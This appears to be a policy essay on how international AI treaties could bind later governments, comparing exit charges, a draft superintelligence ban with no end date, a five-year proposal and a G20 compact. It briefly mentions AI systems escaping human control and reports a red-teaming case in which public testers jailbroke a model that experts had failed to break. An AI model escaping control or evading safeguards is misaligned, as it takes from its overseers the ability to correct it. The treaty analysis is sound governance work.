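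The argument could still apply to a joint project in some circumstances. Scher and colleagues list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting their proposed ban. If that project were the only lawful place to build advanced AI, a departing member might take trained staff and secret methods with it and start a rival. The project might also do safety research that the remaining members could not afford without the departing member. Even then, a treaty could let the member leave but require it to protect secrets, return hardware and pay for research already under way.

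Finke thinks a single global project could slow the race between companies and make AI development more democratic. The project could also become powerful relative to any one member. If lifting the ban required a particular state to join the project, that state's government could keep the ban in force for everyone by staying out.

Advocates of a joint project often take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. Elliot Jones discussed a "CERN for AI" in Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues' essay collection *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024). Finke does not set out how a state would join or leave a global project, but existing scientific bodies show what the terms might be. Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. A state that leaves the European Space Agency must keep paying its share of existing contracts. The agreement behind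 ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, allows no exit for the first ten years, and a member that leaves after that still owes its share of the construction cost. ITER's rule is stricter because its members supply different parts of one machine, which may not work if a part is missing.

### The price of leaving early

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country joins a ten-year AI project at £200 million a year. After four years, a newly elected government wants to leave. Its departure would cost the project £150 million for ending leases and moving researchers. Under one version of the treaty, the country would owe that amount, and under another it would owe its six remaining years of contributions, or £1.2 billion.

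| Choice after year four | Already paid | Still to pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay for ten years | £800 million | £1,200 million | £2,000 million |
| Leave and pay the unwinding costs | £800 million | £150 million | £950 million |
| Leave and pay all remaining contributions | £800 million | £1,200 million | £2,000 million |

With the smaller charge, the new government would leave if it valued the last six years of membership at less than £1,050 million. With the larger one, leaving saves no money, so it would leave only if membership did the country more harm than good. The larger charge is even harsher if it is due at once. At 5 per cent interest, six yearly payments of £200 million starting in a year are worth about £1,015 million today, so a government that left would pay about £185 million more than one that stayed, and would also lose access to the project.

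The £150 million charge covers real costs, as the exit charge in the British–EU food agreement is meant to, and leaves the new majority free to choose. The £1,200 million charge is eight times those costs and mainly deters leaving. A charge above £150 million could be fair if the other members had relied on the leaver's money. For example, if the project had signed £500 million of contracts because of this country's membership, and could neither cancel them nor find another use for what it had bought, a fair charge would be £650 million. A charge of £1,200 million would be fair only if nearly all the future spending were already committed and the leaver's share of the computing power were worthless to anyone else. That is unlikely, since computing power is easy to sell.

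The risk of catastrophe would not justify the larger exit charge of £1,200 million either. A country that pays it and leaves has funded the project but can still build dangerous AI, unless a separate promise forbids it. The funding commitment and the ban on building dangerous AI should therefore have separate exit clauses, so that a government can stop funding the project and still be bound by the ban.

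### A ban with no end date

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of extinction from AI, published the most detailed draft of a ban. It would forbid training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and training with more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was already in public use, had taken about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research leading towards superintelligence, or AI far smarter than humans. To check compliance with the research ban, the United States and China could interview scientists and place auditors in some organisations.

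Under Article XV, the agreement has no end date. A state may withdraw for extraordinary events, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the withdrawing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must either permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or transfer them to controllers approved by the agreement's governing council.

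A state that leaves the agreement can still face enforcement. If credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence, other states may take "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Sanctions and visa bans normally come first, but the article also allows cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. Members promise not to retaliate against a state that acts within these rules.

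Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties on a withdrawing country go beyond those in past withdrawal clauses. They fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow. They also mention harsher barriers to withdrawal, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, but leave these out of the draft. The notice period is long because dismantling data centres and checking the result take time.

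But the right to withdraw is much weaker than it looks, because a new government that left would have less choice about AI than one that stayed. With most treaties, a state that leaves regains the freedom it gave up. Under this draft, a member may keep running existing AI models on its monitored chips, while a former member has to surrender its large clusters.

The legal basis for enforcing the ban differs between former members and states that never joined. A former member accepted Article XV when it ratified, so its remaining duties resemble those under a survival clause with no time limit. A state that never joined has no such duties, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. Against such a state, Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers doubt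 that it permits force against a danger that is not yet imminent.

The moral case for enforcement does not depend on consent in the same way. If building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, no electorate has a right to build it, and a ban takes away nothing that later voters were entitled to. But if the danger turns out to be small or manageable, a country that changed its mind about the ban would lose its AI industry and face the threat of attack for no good reason. It therefore matters a great deal who can reconsider the estimate of the danger, and how.

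### What a new government could still change

A newly elected government in a member state would still decide most AI policy. It could tax AI companies, regulate how employers and schools use existing models, and fund self-driving cars or specialised medical tools, both of which the draft deliberately allows. It would also set the domestic penalties for breaking the ban, though these would have to be strong enough to deter violations.

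A government without a seat on the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, would have very little power over the ban itself. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and the council could admit others later. Under Article XIV, it could amend the agreement by consensus, without the other parties' approval. Those parties could send recommendations, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years, which could only assess the agreement. A technical body could change definitions and methods, subject to the council's veto. A government elected in 2035 could therefore inherit stricter limits than its predecessor ratified.

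Only one of the two founding members, the United States, holds competitive national elections. Only Americans, about 4 per cent of the world's population, could therefore vote to replace a member of the council. Even a new American government would need China's consent to relax the ban, and China could ask for something unrelated in return.

Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the council can act quickly, and consensus so that it can resist short-term pressure to relax the limits. Speed is a good reason to let a small council tighten a limit in an emergency, but a much weaker reason to let it decide whether the ban should continue. The review conference could make that decision instead, with a large majority of the parties able to end the ban. This would come much closer to the realistic prospect of reform that Hohnerlein requires of a treaty that is hard to leave.

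The draft also needs a clearer way to end. Besides the global project, Scher and colleagues suggest that the ban could end once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse would have to be in place. But Articles XIV and XV do not oblige the council to lift the ban when these conditions are met, so a government that could show they were met would still have to persuade both Washington and Beijing.

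### Five years, then a decision

Finke's proposal of July 2026 focuses on how an agreement should end. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. During the first five years, a new organisation would draft relaxation conditions, and the limit would loosen once AI developers or governments had met them. The conditions would have to deal with AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

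| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| If the parties disagree about the future | The ban continues | The agreement can end |
| Who decides on relaxation | The Executive Council, by consensus | The parties, on a proposal from the new organisation |
| Notice of withdrawal | Twelve months | Four months |
| Duties after withdrawal | Surrender of large chip clusters, with enforcement if necessary | Left open |

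Five years is about one parliamentary term, the period that Bavaria's constitutional court treated as the normal limit. Many of the governments in office when the five years end would have come to power after the signing, and they would help decide the conditions for relaxing the limits on AI. Finke borrows the idea of a second stage from the ozone agreements. In 1985 states promised mainly to cooperate on research, and two years later they agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would impose limits from the start and leave only the conditions for loosening them until later.

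A fixed term makes a treaty's survival depend on who holds office when the term ends. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to expire on 5 February 2021. Donald Trump left office without extending it, and Joe Biden's administration completed a five-year extension two days before the deadline. The treaty allowed only one extension and lapsed in February 2026.

The problem grows with the number of parties. NATO has 32 members, so Finke's agreement would have 33. If each party independently had a 98 per cent chance of accepting a set of conditions, all 33 would accept only about half the time. Finke suggests that the parties could let an agreed subset of them decide instead. That would make the treaty more durable, but voters in countries outside the subset would lose their say.

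Scher and colleagues want a long notice period to protect the states that remain in the agreement, whereas Finke wants a short one to protect the state that leaves. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice so that signatories can withdraw in time to keep their lead.

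Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. The withdrawal clause is meant to address foreign rivals, and it would only accidentally help a new government that simply disagreed about the danger. Even so, a government determined to leave could probably find events to cite.

### Accuracy and sovereignty

A relaxation condition is accurate, in Finke's sense, if it shows whether the world has dealt with the risks. A good condition would also preserve sovereignty by leaving each state a plausible way out if its view of the risks changed. These aims conflict. An expert panel might measure the danger well, but a government that disagreed with the panel would still be bound by its verdict. A right to leave for extraordinary events lets a government act on its own judgement, but a state can use it even if the danger has not fallen.

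Accurate testing is also hard. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a combined 3,000 hours, yet none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If passing the first test had been a condition for relaxing the limit, governments would have relaxed it because of a safeguard that didn't hold.

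Counting accidents has the opposite weakness. If governments could relax the limit only after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The absence of incidents under a ban would also be weak evidence of what would happen without it.

Of the seven types of condition that Finke compares, only one, progress in safety research and in society's readiness, rates highly for accuracy, and its rating for sovereignty is middling. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and does moderately well on sovereignty, but it rates poorly for accuracy because it can expire whether or not AI has become safer.

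Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, ahead of ease of verification and precedent, reasoning that governments that fear AI as much as an earlier generation feared nuclear war will accept less freedom in return for more safety. But Finke also assumes that no state can switch off another's chips. If so, a government that feels trapped might break the agreement, and it may be worth losing some accuracy to keep that government in.

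### A term that is both too long and too short

Scher and colleagues believe a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to be ready for one lasting decades. Yet governments' views of AI can change within months. Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He cited a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". A year earlier, Scher and colleagues had cited independent experts whose median estimates of when AI research would be automated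 ranged from 2028 to 2033.

A ten-year treaty signed in 2028 would rest on forecasts that might look badly wrong by 2030, in either direction. The institute warned that AI could outpace human control but called itself "highly uncertain."

A hypothetical calculation shows why no fixed length solves the problem. Suppose each year of research has a 10 per cent chance of making advanced AI safe enough to build, and everyone can tell when this has happened.

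| Length of the ban | Chance that it ends too soon | Average time it continues unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59 per cent | 0.9 years |
| 7 years | 48 per cent | 1.8 years |
| 20 years | 12 per cent | 11.2 years |

A five-year ban will probably end before the research succeeds. A twenty-year ban will probably last long enough, but on average it delays the benefits of safe AI by more than a decade. A ban that ended as soon as the research succeeded would avoid both errors, but people would disagree about whether it had succeeded.

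Frequent renewal votes could end a ban that is still needed. If each vote had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the ban would survive ten votes only 35 per cent of the time. When a ban guards against a danger this severe, it is better for the ban to continue by default, with the parties able to end or loosen it by a large majority every two or three years. A large majority would be easier to reach than unanimity, and one reckless government could not end the ban alone.

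Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needed 10²⁴ operations when a five-year agreement began would need only about 4 × 10²¹ when it ended, which is below the level at which their draft would begin monitoring. This is why they want to restrict research as well as computing power. Finke's proposal, which limits only computing power, would slow development but not stop it, and governments would probably have to tighten the limit before the five years were up. They would then have to ask voters to accept more than the original treaty contained.

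### What voters and critics have said

Finke considers public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain but finds little data from most other countries. In a YouGov poll of British adults that *Time* magazine reported in February 2025, 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in 2023 that 51 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent opposed one. Both polls are old for such a fast-moving subject, and neither covered whether a later government should be able to leave a ban, or whether people would accept a ban that China could keep in force.

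Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and wide scientific agreement that it was safe. Scher and colleagues cite the statement, but their possible conditions for lifting the ban do not include a test of public support. Adding one would give voters a say in ending the ban, although it would be hard to decide how much support was enough, and in which countries.

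The most powerful opponent of international control has been the American government. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. His objection applies to any outside authority, however easy it is to leave, and appeals more to national sovereignty than to the rights of future voters. But a country can keep its sovereignty while its citizens have very little say over AI. Moveable Feed's newsletter *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026) describes a complaint from the political left that loose rules leave policy to the companies that profit from them.

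Scher and colleagues make a similar point in response to the charge that their plan would help authoritarian governments. They argue that without a ban, one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse of the monitoring system, they propose defining its powers narrowly, having several states oversee it and making its work more transparent. Their argument is a good one against leaving AI to a few companies, but it is less persuasive as a defence of a council with two founding members, because keeping AI out of the control of a few people does not require concentrating power in such a council.

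### The Manchester Compact

The "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, the proposal closest to negotiation, would commit later governments to much less. Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree the compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of criminals and other malicious users.

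The announcement does not mention legal force, a duration or a right to withdraw. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes for agreement at the leaders' summit in November 2027 and wants international principles to come before a British law on AI, which has no timetable. He has also said that the world cannot wait until that summit to act. According to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), the Greek news site Enikos' summary of a Politico analysis, the first task is to get agreement on technical standards.

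The compact will probably be a political declaration, because the G20 cannot compel anyone, as Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The article reports that the United States planned to ask the other members in September not to create any new bodies to govern AI. Days later, according to A Moveable Feed, the G20 approved American-backed guidelines in favour of "flexible" rules, and China accepted them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. They may be open to persuasion. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

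A declaration can still influence later governments. Enikos reports that Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency, in 2009, to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board that year. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but governments have written many of the board's standards into their own laws. Stan expects the G20's language on AI to become a reference point for national governments in a similar way.

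The compact would constrain later voters about as little as an international commitment can. Britain's next election is due less than two years after the planned summit, and a new government could abandon the compact without giving notice or paying anything. Governments of the same party can change course too. In February 2025 Britain, then under Keir Starmer, joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris.

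That freedom is also the compact's main weakness. A government that stopped risky AI projects at home could not be sure that the others would still do so after their next elections. If the danger is as serious as the AI Security Institute fears, the compact's standards for testing and reporting incidents would be useful mainly as preparation for a treaty. Governments could use them to learn whether they can check one another's conduct before asking voters to accept a ban that is hard to leave.
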